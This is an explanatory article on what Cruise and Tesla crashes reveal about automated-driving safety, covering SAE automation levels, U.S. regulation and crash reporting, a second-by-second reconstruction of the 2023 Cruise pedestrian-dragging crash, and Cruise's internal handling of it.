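# Cruise and Tesla crashes as evidence on the safety of automated driving

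## The two companies, the levels of automation and the regulators

Cruise and Tesla are American companies that put driving software on public roads, and federal investigators have examined crashes involving both companies' vehicles. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran robotaxis (taxis with nobody at the wheel) in San Francisco and a few other cities until late 2023. Tesla, the electric car maker, has sold driver-assistance systems to private owners since 2015 under the names Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, and has run robotaxis since 2025. The crashes are evidence about where a system is fit to operate, whether human supervisors are reliable, and how far a system's marketed ability exceeds its actual ability.

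### Who keeps the car safe

Engineers sort driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (all the driving, on any road a person could manage). SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, defines the levels in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), and American regulators have adopted its definitions unchanged. Levels 2 and 4 are mainly the ones relevant to Cruise and Tesla.

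A Level 2 system, or driver-assistance system, steers and controls speed. The driver does the rest: watches the road, notices what the software has missed, and acts. SAE International gives the reason plainly. A Level 2 feature can recognise and respond to only some of the events on a road, so a person has to cover the remainder. The human is the safety mechanism. (The car may also have automatic emergency braking, but that is a separate function that cuts in for a moment, and nobody designs a Level 2 system on the assumption that it will always be enough.)

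A Level 4 system is a kind of automated driving system that does all the driving within set conditions, and it must be designed to work without relying on a human. After a failure, the vehicle has to reach a minimal risk condition, meaning a stable stopped state, without help from anyone inside. A person in the driver's seat counts as a passenger and may be asleep. SAE International illustrates the difference with a sticking brake that pulls a car to the left in stop-and-go traffic. At Level 2 the driver feels the pull and corrects it or switches the system off, whereas a Level 4 system has to detect the drift, steer against it and keep driving in a limited way until it can stop safely.

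Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, are Level 2. Cruise's robotaxis were Level 4, and so, by design, are Tesla's.

A higher level of automation does not necessarily mean a more capable system. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have been Level 4 for decades because nothing gets in their way. A Level 3 system, which drives itself but may call on a person to take over, has a much harder job on open roads in bad weather. The manufacturer assigns the level according to what it set out to build, and SAE International holds that no set of tests could determine it. The Level 2 label on FSD is therefore Tesla's statement about who must watch the road, not a finding about how well the software drives.

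By the same rule, a Level 4 prototype is still classified as Level 4 while a safety monitor, an employee who can intervene, rides along to catch its mistakes. A clean crash record then reflects the work of both the software and the monitor, and it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

Robotaxis have no driver but still rely on remote assistance staff, who see through a vehicle's cameras and advise it, for instance that the object in its lane is an empty bag. At some services, staff also move the vehicles remotely. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told shareholders in December 2026 that staff currently move stuck vehicles this way, according to Modern Robotics' *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026).

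### Where a system may drive, and how a car checks on its driver

Every system below Level 5 has an operational design domain, the conditions (roads, speeds, weather, light) in which its maker designed it to work. A robotaxi's domain can be very narrow. When Cruise first charged for driverless rides, in 2022, its permit covered selected San Francisco streets between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at no more than 30 mph, and ruled out heavy rain and fog. The domain of a driver-assistance system is more often a type of road. Tesla's manuals told owners to use Autosteer, the lane-steering half of Autopilot, on divided highways with entry and exit ramps and no cross traffic.

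SAE International's standard assumes that the maker of a Level 3 or Level 4 system builds it to check that it is within its domain and to run only there. The standard makes no such assumption about Level 2. A Cruise robotaxi could not set off for a street beyond its map, but for years a Tesla driver could switch on Autosteer on a road with crossings, and little but the manual discouraged it. A Level 2 system can be restricted to its domain too. General Motors' own driver-assistance system, Super Cruise, works only on highways that the company has mapped.

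Enforcement has a price, which the passenger pays. As Lambert (2026), in *Tesla Cybercab turns 10-minute Austin trip into 70-minute detour*, relates, one rider's short trip in September 2026 took seven times as long as it should have because the robotaxi could not use highways. That is irritating, but a vehicle that keeps off roads its maker has not cleared it for is doing the right thing. (A narrow domain is not proof of weak software, incidentally. SAE International points out that companies also draw these limits for business reasons.)

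A Level 2 system depends on an attentive driver, so the car needs a way to check whether the driver is paying attention. Driver monitoring does this with a torque sensor in the steering column, a camera in the cabin, or both. The torque sensor detects the slight resistance of hands on the wheel, but not where the driver is looking. A camera can track the driver's head and eyes, though darkness or sunglasses may prevent it from doing so. A driver engagement system combines driver monitoring with the warnings, lockouts and other controls meant to keep the driver attentive.

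SAE International considers driver monitoring useful mainly at Levels 2 and 3, as a countermeasure to misuse, which it says includes over-reliance caused by complacency. By 2021, the industry's own standard therefore described driver inattention as a known problem. This is relevant to foreseeable misuse, an idea that recurs in the investigations. The term means use that violates the instructions but that the manufacturer could have expected and designed against.

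### The two companies, 2015 to 2026

- **October 2015.** Tesla released Autopilot to owners, combining adaptive cruise control with Autosteer.
- **March 2016.** General Motors announced that it would buy Cruise, then a San Francisco startup.
- **October 2016.** Tesla began selling "Full Self-Driving" as an option, years before it could deliver driving on city streets.
- **October 2020.** California allowed Cruise to test cars with nobody at the wheel. In the same month Tesla gave a first group of customers a test version of FSD for city streets.
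- **June 2022.** California allowed Cruise to charge for driverless rides at night in part of San Francisco.
- **August 2023.** California extended this to the whole city at all hours.
- **October 2023.** A Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian on 2 October. The state suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise then halted driverless operation everywhere.
- **Spring 2024.** Tesla added the word "Supervised" to FSD's name.
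- **December 2024.** General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business and turned Cruise's work towards driver assistance.
- **June 2025.** Tesla opened a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, using ordinary Model Y cars with a safety monitor in the passenger seat.
- **September 2026.** Tesla began commercial service in Austin with the Cybercab, a two-seater without a steering wheel or pedals.

Cruise's robotaxi service never resumed, while Tesla's is growing. 新浪汽车's *特斯拉股东大会* (2026), a Chinese report on Tesla's December 2026 shareholder meeting, lists the service as operating in eight cities in Texas and Florida. According to Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, the Cybercab runs only in Austin and Dallas, with Miami due on 10 December. Tesla did not explain whether the ten million miles in that title include supervised driving, which makes the figure hard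 to use. Waymo, the Alphabet subsidiary that leads the American robotaxi business, has passed 200 million miles.

Tesla's supervised driver assistance has 1.7 million paying users worldwide, and version 15 began to reach North American cars on 21 November, according to 凤凰网's *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026). Most of what Tesla's software does on public roads still depends on a customer supervising the car to keep it safe.

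### Who oversees them

A new car model can go on sale in the United States without federal approval. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes safety standards, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet them, and the agency checks afterwards if it sees reason to. In the European Union, approval is required before sale, so Tesla's driver assistance reached Finland and Italy only in late 2026, after the authorities there had cleared it.

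A manufacturer whose vehicle does not meet the standards can ask for an exemption, but the law then caps production at 2,500 vehicles a year. This cap gives manufacturers a reason to self-certify instead. Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* recounts how Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, tried this in 2022 with a vehicle that had no manual controls. NHTSA questioned the certification, and after a dispute of about two years Zoox applied for an exemption, which it received in 2026. Tesla has now self-certified the Cybercab, and NHTSA opened an audit of that certification on the day commercial service began (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026).

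These standards cover the vehicle and its equipment, such as brakes, lights, mirrors and wipers. None of them tests whether software can drive competently in traffic, so federal oversight of driving software relies mostly on the law on defects. Manufacturers must recall any vehicle with a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety, and this duty extends to driving software because NHTSA classes it as motor vehicle equipment.

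NHTSA begins a defect investigation with a preliminary evaluation, prompted by complaints or crash reports, in which it asks the manufacturer for data and looks for a pattern. If it still suspects a defect, it upgrades the case to an engineering analysis, in which it examines more crashes, runs its own tests and often compares the vehicles with those of other makers. It may then close the case or press for a recall. If the company refuses, NHTSA can order a recall after a public hearing and defend the order in court. It rarely has to, because companies nearly always file the recall themselves, sometimes while denying that anything is wrong.

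In law, a recall is a formal notice that a vehicle has a safety defect or breaks a standard, together with a free remedy. Despite the name, the car need not be returned. When the fault is in software, the remedy can be an update that the car downloads overnight, and both Cruise and Tesla have carried out such recalls. An update reaches a whole fleet quickly and cheaply, but it may not fix the problem, and NHTSA can open a further inquiry, called a recall query, to find out whether it did.

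The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) selects individual crashes, reconstructs them, determines a probable cause and issues recommendations to companies, regulators and others. It cannot compel anyone to follow them. Its investigations are detailed, and it is free to criticise NHTSA as well as the manufacturers.

States license drivers, and some also license driverless services. In California, a robotaxi company needs a permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to run vehicles without a driver and another from the Public Utilities Commission to carry paying passengers. Cruise needed both. Texas requires less. A company attests that its vehicles meet state requirements and federal safety standards, and the state then authorises the company rather than each model. Tesla has held this authorisation since 24 May 2026 and did not have to tell the state before adding Cybercabs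 to its fleet, according to Axios' *Feds probe Tesla's Cybercabs; Texas takes back seat*. Texas therefore relies on Tesla's word that the Cybercab meets federal standards, as does the federal agency until it audits.

### What companies must report

NHTSA's Standing General Order supplies much of the public crash data. Before 2021, the agency learned of crashes with these systems late and unevenly. That year it ordered manufacturers and operators to report them. The version now in force, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), covers any crash on a public road in which the system was active at any time from 30 seconds before the crash began until it ended. This window ensures that a crash is still covered if the system hands back control or the driver takes over just before impact.

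What companies must report depends on the kind of system.

| Result of the crash | Level 2 | Levels 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, or someone taken to hospital for treatment | Within five days | Within five days |
| A pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user struck | Within five days | Within five days |
| Air bag deployment | Within five days | Within five days |
| A vehicle towed away, none of the above | No report | Within five days |
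| Only property damage, probably above $1,000 | No report | Monthly |
| Lesser property damage, if the vehicle crashed alone or struck another vehicle or an object | No report | Monthly |

The time limit for reporting a crash starts when the company has notice of it. A news story or a lawsuit counts as notice, even if the company has not verified it. Late or untruthful reports can bring penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

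A company may ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the software version, the crash narrative, and whether the vehicle was inside its operational design domain. Withholding the last item deprives outsiders of the only field that directly concerns where a system is fit to operate. NHTSA also warns in its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* that the crash counts are not rates, because companies do not have to report how many miles their vehicles drive.

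### The kinds of evidence

No single kind of evidence settles all three matters. A reconstruction can establish how a system failed in one crash, but not how often it fails. The Cruise crash of October 2023 comes first because its record is unusually full, followed by the company's internal records, which show what its staff knew and told regulators. Next come the NTSB's reconstructions of fatal Autopilot crashes and NHTSA's review of hundreds more crashes, where repeated patterns begin to appear. Those crashes raise the suspicion that people supervise automation poorly, which experiments on drivers can test. The federal investigations of FSD and the short history of Tesla's robotaxis bring the record up to 2026. Crash rates come after these because they mean little without knowing who was supervising and on which roads. Court findings and surveys then cover what Tesla promised and what drivers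 understood by it. Safety analysis comes last and covers what either company would have had to demonstrate before putting its system on the road.

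## The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023, second by second

At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, near the corner of Fifth and Market Streets in San Francisco, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman who was crossing the road and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi ran over her, stopped, and then drove about 20 feet with her underneath. *In a single night* (Mathews, 2024) reports that she reached hospital in critical condition and later went home, and that Cruise settled with her for between $8 million and $12 million.

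The most detailed account of the crash is a root cause analysis by Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise hired. Cruise (2024) redacted large parts of it and published it as an appendix to a report by its law firm, Quinn Emanuel. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Philip Koopman (2024), who studies the safety of automated vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, combined the timings scattered across both documents into one sequence and drew the engineering lessons that both firms had left outside the scope of their reports.

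Exponent relied on data and documents from Cruise, said it could not guarantee that they were complete, and did not have time to examine every relevant part of the software. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, adds that Exponent is known for working with defendants, and that Cruise hid even the number of cameras on the car. Koopman recommends assuming that both reports show Cruise in the best possible light. If they do, the many findings against Cruise are easier to believe than those in its favour, which need checking. Exponent's published timings are precise enough to check some of them.

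### From the green light to the final stop

The robotaxi, a converted Chevrolet Bolt with nobody inside, was waiting at a red light in the right-hand lane, with the Nissan beside it on the left. When the light turned green, both cars set off across Market Street towards the crosswalk on the far side. The woman then stepped into the crosswalk against a "Do Not Walk" signal, crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. She seems to have been signalling to the oncoming drivers and does not appear to have looked towards the Nissan.

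The table gives Exponent's figures, largely as Koopman arranged them. Times are measured from the moment the robotaxi first touched the pedestrian, so negative times are before the impact. The speed limit was 25 mph.

| Time (seconds) | Event | Robotaxi's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −38.3 | The robotaxi starts tracking the woman, who is on the pavement | Slowing for the red light |
| −7.9 | She enters the crosswalk, in front of the robotaxi | 5.5 mph |
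| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane | 13.5 mph |
| −4.8 | The paths that the software predicts for her and for the Nissan cross | Rising |
| −4.7 | She stops in front of the Nissan | 15.0 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph, without having braked | 17.6 mph |
| −1.17 | She comes off the Nissan | 17.9 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead of it | 18.4 mph |
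| −0.25 | The software sends commands to brake and to steer right | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her | 18.6 mph |
| +0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her | Falling |
| +1.78 | It stops | 0 |
| +1.83 | It sets off again, dragging her | Up to 7.7 mph |
| +5.8 | A mismatch between the wheels' speeds triggers a stop | Falling |
| +8.8 | It comes to rest with a rear tyre on her leg | 0 |

(Exponent's account is not perfectly consistent. Its summary has the Nissan's brake lights coming on a tenth of a second after the car struck the woman. Its main text has them coming on a tenth of a second after she came off the car, some 1.7 seconds later. The discrepancy does not affect the robotaxi's own movements.)

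### A separate forecast for each road user

The robotaxi had a clear view of the woman as it approached. Its software had classified her as a pedestrian and tracked her for half a minute. When she stepped in front of the car, the software predicted that she would leave the lane before the car arrived, and the car kept accelerating. Its speed more than doubled in the 2.6 seconds she spent in its lane.

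The prediction was correct, but Koopman objects to the robotaxi accelerating because of it, since a car that speeds up towards a pedestrian has less time to respond if she turns back or falls. He also thinks the robotaxi may have broken California law, which requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down or take any other action needed for her safety. That wording is somewhat open to interpretation, and the police cited the Nissan's driver and the woman. But the loss of reaction time is a safety problem whether or not the robotaxi broke the law.

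The next failure was that the software did not check whether two other road users were about to hit each other. A neural network predicted a path for each road user, but the planning software checked only whether any of those paths would conflict with the robotaxi's own. At −4.8 seconds the predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but according to Exponent, the system "did not consider the potential of a collision" between them. The robotaxi briefly moved slightly to the right within its lane, possibly because she was standing in the next lane, and continued to speed up. Just under two seconds later the Nissan hit her in full view of the robotaxi's cameras.

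In internal discussions, some Cruise staff called the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such a collision "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". It is hard to predict where a person will land after a car throws her over its roof, but Koopman argues that the robotaxi did not need to. A woman stranded in the next lane with a car coming at her was reason enough to slow down. She could also have noticed the Nissan and run back in front of the robotaxi, and slowing down would have helped then too.

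A rule to slow down whenever a crash looks likely in the next lane would be useful because it does not depend on hindsight about one freak trajectory. It would apply to many different accidents, including ones that no engineer had imagined.

### Losing the woman, then braking late

Within a second of the Nissan hitting the woman, the robotaxi was tracking her only intermittently. She was on the Nissan's bonnet and then its roof, and no longer looked or moved much like someone walking. The software last classified her correctly 0.3 seconds before the robotaxi hit her. By then it was also detecting an unknown object, and "occupied space" in the lane ahead.

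Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, describes this as the software in essence forgetting her. A person a car has just hit a few feet away must still be nearby, even if the sensors cannot find her. He suggests that an automated driving system should keep allowing for people it has lost track of. Cruise's system did not, which mattered even more once she was under the Cruise car.

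Cruise had programmed the software to treat an unidentified object in the road as a possible pedestrian. This precaution worked, and the robotaxi braked hard for the occupied space, but it braked late. The woman landed in its lane 0.78 seconds before impact. A collision checker predicted the impact 0.41 seconds before it happened, and the braking command followed at 0.25 seconds before. Between her landing and the braking command, the car sped up from 18.4 to 19.1 mph. It then slowed by only half a mile per hour before it hit her, and most of the braking took effect after the impact.

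Half a second is quick by human standards, but robotaxi companies commonly argue that their cars will be safer because computers react faster than people. Koopman accepts that some delay is unavoidable and that there is a trade-off, since software that brakes at the first hint of an obstacle will also brake for things that are not there, which creates other risks.

### Whether the first impact was avoidable

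Exponent calculated that the last moment at which a braking command would have prevented any contact, allowing for the lag in the brakes, was 0.78 seconds before the impact. That was also when the woman landed in the lane, so the robotaxi could have avoided her only by reacting to her landing with no delay, which no real system can do. Responding earlier than it did would still have made the impact less severe, but Exponent did not calculate by how much.

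The robotaxi had earlier warnings, however, and Exponent's conclusions about them are more favorable to Cruise than its figures justify. Exponent says that the collision "may not have been avoidable" even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting the woman. But the Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi reached her, so software that reacted to that impact would have had more than two seconds before the braking deadline. When Cruise announced the findings in a blog post, it dropped the "may" and wrote that its vehicle "unavoidably struck her".

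Exponent also argues that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her. It assumes that a driver typically needs 2.0 to 3.0 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, and another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to brake from the robotaxi's speed. The total is 3.1 to 4.2 seconds, but only 2.9 seconds were available after the Nissan struck her.

The sum understates the driver's chance of avoiding the woman. A car only has to stop short of her, and because it covers less ground as it slows, it can still be moving at the moment it would otherwise have hit her. That is why Exponent's deadline for the robotaxi to start braking was 0.78 seconds before impact rather than 1.1 or more. If the same deadline applies to a person, a driver who responded in 2.0 seconds would have been braking 0.9 seconds before the impact, just in time. One who needed 3.0 seconds would have hit her without braking.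 A driver who became alarmed when she stopped in front of the Nissan, at −4.7 seconds, could have taken 3.0 seconds to respond and still avoided her.

This calculation is rough, and Exponent is right that some drivers would have missed the danger because of glare, the windscreen pillar or surprise. Many people would probably have hit her, but that does not mean the impact was unavoidable for a person, or for a computer that had tracked both parties throughout.

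Koopman also objects that Exponent's standard of comparison keeps changing. When the robotaxi accelerates towards a pedestrian, Exponent treats it as a highly capable machine that can predict with certainty that she will be gone. When it fails to stop in time, Exponent compares it with an ordinary human, who could not have reacted that fast either. When it drives over a person whose legs are in view of its camera, Exponent treats it as an immature technology in a new situation. A consistent standard would have led to a harsher judgment of Cruise in at least one of these cases.

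### A run-over classed as a side impact

After a collision, Cruise's software estimated how severe it was and chose a response. The estimate depended partly on what the car had hit and whether the impact was at the front, the rear or one of the sides. In making this estimate, the software treated everything other than a motor vehicle or similarly large object as a person, so it did not matter that it had stopped recognising the woman as a pedestrian.

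The location of the impact did matter. The software estimated it from the positions of objects tracked just before contact by the lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The woman was lying so close to the front of the car that its body hid most of her from the lidar. Only one leg was visible, bent up and out towards the next lane. The software therefore wrongly placed her beside the car and classified the contact as a side impact.

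Cruise's vehicles may have had a broader problem detecting objects near the ground. An unnamed former employee told Mathews that the robotaxis could not detect things that were too low, and that staff joked about one running over the mayor's cat. This is one person's recollection, but it is consistent with the blind spot in Exponent's reconstruction.

A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, and the car would have stayed where it was. The software instead responded to the supposed side impact with a milder "outermost lane stop", in which the car pulls over to the edge of the road. The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, but the software's map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the system did not register the spot as a valid place to stop. About 0.05 seconds after stopping, the car moved off to find a better one.

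Exponent names the side-impact error as the root cause of this movement and the map error as a contributing factor. Koopman regards map errors as inevitable, so a system has to be safe even when its map is wrong. The same could be said of errors in estimating where the impact fell. Cruise had let the decision to drive away from a possible pedestrian depend on a measurement that was least reliable when the pedestrian was very close.

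### Pulling over with a person underneath

Despite further signs that something was wrong, the software did not infer that somebody was under the car. The woman's feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera from the impact until the car's final stop, but the software detected them only briefly and did not classify or track them. The anti-lock brakes had activated when a front wheel ran over her, and the traction control reacted to the resistance of her body two seconds after the car moved off again.

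Koopman suspects that the training data contained no pictures of legs sticking out from under the vehicle. Data from ordinary driving contains few crashes and even fewer of their aftermaths. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) describes a driving model that had learned only from successful drives in a simulator. After a collision, the model often kept accelerating and hit something else, because it had no example of what to do. The comparison with Cruise is limited, because Cruise's engineers had chosen to make the car pull over after some collisions.

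The dragging ended by luck after about 20 feet. The left rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, and a monitor designed to catch malfunctions registered the mismatch as a fault in the car, which brought it to a stop. According to Quinn Emanuel's report, the manoeuvre could otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

The robotaxi had also requested remote assistance, but its software did not wait for an answer. Staff in Arizona connected within about five seconds, when the car was already dragging the pedestrian. The car had stopped for only a twentieth of a second, too briefly for any remote operator to intervene. Koopman proposes that after any collision that might involve a person, the car should stay stopped until a human has looked at the scene.

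A robotaxi that stays where it stopped blocks traffic, sometimes including ambulances and fire engines. San Francisco officials had complained about this for months. Koopman speculates that these complaints may have encouraged Cruise to program its cars to pull over immediately. Exponent reviewed Cruise's documents on where its cars could pull over and why, but Cruise redacted the findings.

The robotaxi pulled over to reach what the industry calls a minimal risk condition. Koopman points out that, despite the name, the risk that remains once the car has stopped need not be minimal in any objective sense. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) argues that a manoeuvre should be called minimal-risk only if the vehicle has first analysed its surroundings. The pull-over failed that test. It addressed the danger of standing in traffic but not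 the much greater danger to the person under the car. The robotaxi had already stopped and should have stayed where it was.

### Why no component had failed

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. The car had flagged its right front camera for recalibration that morning, and technicians had cleaned the sensors and completed the calibration tests before noon. Apart from the mislabelled map, everything seems to have worked as Cruise designed it to.

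Engineers call the problem a functional insufficiency, which is a limit in what a system can do, or a gap in what its designers specified, that makes it dangerous in some situations even though nothing has broken. The lidar, for example, was not faulty, but its position on the car kept it from detecting most of a person lying just in front. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the car industry has separate safety standards for malfunctions and insufficiencies.

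*Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (2025) counts a fallback strategy as a gap in the specification if it cannot safely handle situations its designers could have foreseen. The pull-over was such a gap, because designers could have foreseen a person trapped under a car after a collision, even if they could not have foreseen how this woman got there. The map error is harder to classify, since a mislabelled lane edge looks like an ordinary mistake. Exponent counted it as a contributing factor but reported no software fault.

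An inspection of this robotaxi would have found no broken part to replace. The weakness was in its software, so every other car in the fleet running the same software could have done the same thing.

Cruise's permits allowed the car to operate at that place and time, it was well under the speed limit, and Koopman notes that the investigators did not blame the environment. The robotaxi was unprepared for the moments just after a crash involving other people, which an operational design domain (the conditions in which a system is designed to operate) does not normally mention.

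### How far the hit-and-run driver explains the crash

Cruise correctly emphasised that a human driver had started the sequence and then fled. Without the Nissan, the woman would not have been lying in the robotaxi's lane, so early news reports that left it out were unfair to the company. Even Smith, a severe critic of Cruise's conduct, thinks "a driverless car dragged a pedestrian" is an unjustifiably incomplete description of the event.

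But the Nissan's driver could have caused only some of the pedestrian's injuries. Koopman observes that this driver had no role in the dragging, which began after the robotaxi had stopped. He adds that other people's mistakes are a normal part of traffic. A company that removes the human driver takes on responsibility for responding sensibly to those mistakes, whoever is to blame.

Cruise could not defend the dragging by comparing its car with a human driver. In the most damaging sentence of its analysis, Exponent, which Cruise was paying, concluded that an alert and attentive person would have realised there had been an impact and "would not have continued driving without further investigating the situation".

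Cruise's leaders also said that the event was extremely rare. After searching its driving records and running simulations, the company later estimated in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) that its collision software could contribute to another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

A tenfold range is not very informative, and a single crash does little to narrow it. Quinn Emanuel's report says that Cruise's vehicles had driven a little over five million miles. If the true rate were one such collision per 10 million miles, the chance of at least one in the first five million would be about 40%. At one per 100 million, it would be about 5%. The crash therefore makes the higher rates in the range more plausible but doesn't rule out the lower ones.

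Neither figure would show that the risk was acceptable. Koopman points out that safety on public roads depends largely on infrequent events, which is why statisticians commonly count deaths per 100 million miles. An event that is very rare for one car can still happen regularly in a large fleet, and Cruise was planning to expand.

A reconstruction of one crash can show how a raised leg led to a wrong location, and how the wrong location led to a pull-over, but not how often the same chain would occur or much about the rest of the safety programme. *CEDAR-42001* (2026) applied an audit checklist for AI in physical systems to the public record of the crash and could assess only 51 of the 159 questions.

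### The recall of 950 vehicles

Cruise submitted a recall report on 2 November 2023 for the collision-detection software in all 950 of its driverless systems. Cruise said that, in certain circumstances, the software could make a car pull over after a collision when it should have stayed where it was. This could happen, it said, when the car had hit a pedestrian who was low on the ground in its path.

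Cruise said that its remedy, a software update, would have kept the robotaxi stationary on 2 October. The recall report does not explain how. The new software may have been better at recognising a frontal impact, or Cruise may have changed the rule to keep the car stationary after a wider range of collisions. The second change would be more reassuring, because it would protect a person even when the software misjudged the location of the impact.

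Cruise installed the update in its supervised test vehicles and promised to install it in the driverless fleet before those cars returned to the road. They never returned, so Cruise never tested the update on the road in a robotaxi with no one at the wheel.

The recall dealt only with what the car did after a collision. It did not cover the car's acceleration towards a pedestrian in a crosswalk or its failure to anticipate that the Nissan would hit her. NHTSA had opened an investigation in October 2023 into whether Cruise's vehicles were exercising appropriate caution around pedestrians, and these two issues were closer to that concern. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the agency's closing summary of the investigation, says it analysed data that included 2,759 reports from Cruise. Of these, 1,113 involved a conflict with a pedestrian and five involved a collision with one. Three of the collisions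 resulted in injuries. In all five, the vehicle had tried to avoid the pedestrian.

Those counts do not show whether the vehicles were cautious enough, because they come without the mileage or any comparison with human drivers. NHTSA closed the investigation in January 2025, citing the recall and the end of Cruise's operations, and did not answer that question.

Zoox, another robotaxi company, has since had a milder version of the same problem. On 8 May 2025, an e-scooter rider ran into a stationary Zoox robotaxi in San Francisco and fell to the ground beside it. The robotaxi then started to move, though it did not touch the rider again. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) explains that at very low speeds the software could lose track of a person lying right next to the vehicle. Zoox paused its driverless operations, updated the software and recalled 270 vehicles.

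## What Cruise's records show about its conduct

Cruise could fix its collision software with an update, but its relations with regulators were harder to repair. They were already poor before the crash and collapsed over the next three weeks as officials worked out what the company had not told them.

### Trouble before the crash

By the summer of 2023, people in San Francisco had seen many Cruise robotaxis stop in the street and stay there, sometimes several at once. Koopman names blocked roads and obstruction of emergency crews as the main sources of tension between the company and the city. Because nobody was at the wheel to move a stuck car, Cruise had to send contractors to recover it.

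On 10 August 2023, after contentious public hearings, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) approved a wider paid service for Cruise. The CPUC's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023) bases the approval on Cruise having satisfied the requirements of the commission's earlier decisions. Two days later, the Los Angeles Times reported that a long line of stopped Cruise cars had clogged streets in the North Beach neighbourhood. About a week after the approval, a Cruise robotaxi collided with a fire engine, injuring the robotaxi's passenger. The DMV then asked Cruise to halve its fleet immediately.

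In December 2022 NHTSA opened an investigation into reports that Cruise's cars braked too hard or became immobilised in traffic, and the investigation was still open when the pedestrian crash happened. Cruise had also recalled 80 vehicles in 2022 after a collision during a left turn, and 300 in 2023 after one of its cars ran into the back of a bus.

These incidents suggest that Cruise's robotaxis, which no longer had safety monitors, regularly got into situations that required a person's help. The incidents do not establish that the robotaxis crashed more often than human drivers. Koopman concludes that Cruise removed the monitors too early, and that business and publicity seem to have weighed more in the decision than safety.

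The first half of that judgement has good support. On 2 October a human monitor might have slowed down when they saw a woman stranded in the next lane, and would almost certainly not have driven off after running her over. The second half is an inference about motive. General Motors had told investors that Cruise aimed to deliver its services "as soon as possible", with safety as "the gating metric", which fits either reading of Cruise's motives. California had also permitted driverless operation, so any misjudgement was not Cruise's alone.

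Cruise relied on remote assistance from contractors in Arizona, 700 to 800 miles away, instead of monitors. Kyle Vogt, the company's chief executive, later said the cars received this help for 2 to 4% of driving time. The contractors did not supervise each car continuously, so the arrangement worked only if the software detected that the car was in difficulty and waited for an answer, but on 2 October the software did not wait.

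### What staff knew, and when

The most detailed source on Cruise's response is the review by its law firm, Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with the CPUC. According to notes a Cruise employee took some days later, one remote operator saw the pedestrian thrown onto the car's bonnet and said "You could see and hear the bumps", and another saw that the car "was already pulling over to the side". Both probably watched part of the dragging as it happened, since they connected while the car was still moving.

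That evidence is second-hand. Quinn Emanuel learned of the two operators only after Cruise's mass layoffs in December. One declined an interview and the other did not reply.

Koopman found no sign that anyone working for Cruise called the emergency services. A bystander called them two minutes after the crash. At 9:49 p.m. Cruise's incident team graded the event "Sev-1", its label for a minor collision, after remote assistance had described it as one. The team did not raise the grade to "Sev-0", for a major incident with injuries, until 11:31 p.m. Koopman points out that the remote staff and the contractors on the scene knew of a serious injury, and that nobody has explained the initial Sev-1 grade.

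One contractor at the scene saw blood and skin on the road two to three car lengths from where the robotaxi came to rest. He took more than 100 photographs and videos, including some of a trail of blood. His pictures were in Cruise's incident database by 2:23 a.m. More than 100 employees opened the database from 5:11 a.m. on, but Cruise could not tell Quinn Emanuel who had looked at the contractor's pictures.

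Meanwhile, over 200 employees passed through an online "war room" that was supposed to establish what had happened and decide what to do next. Instead, they spent most of their effort on the press, because early news stories had blamed the robotaxi and left out the Nissan. Cruise had a written plan for such emergencies, but one employee said staff abandoned it because it was "too manually intensive".

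The complete 45-second video, which showed the dragging, was ready at 2:14 a.m., but nobody received a notification until 6:28. Matt Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, had already worked out from the remote centre's data that the car had driven on with the woman probably underneath it, and he posted this at 3:45 a.m. in a channel with 77 members. Staff discussed it at a 6 a.m. crisis meeting attended by more than 100 people, and the senior leaders discussed it 45 minutes later.

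Luu, a technology writer who published detailed notes on the review, transcribes an exchange from that morning. The chief operating officer had just told Vogt and other leaders that the car had moved another one or two car lengths. Vogt, who was still preparing the case against the other driver, replied by suggesting a simulation of how a Cruise car would have behaved in the Nissan's position, which he thought "might be quite powerful".

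Early that afternoon, the engineering and safety teams asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a quick fix. Vogt and the chief operating officer refused because they thought the data did not justify it, given the fleet's overall record. Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case".

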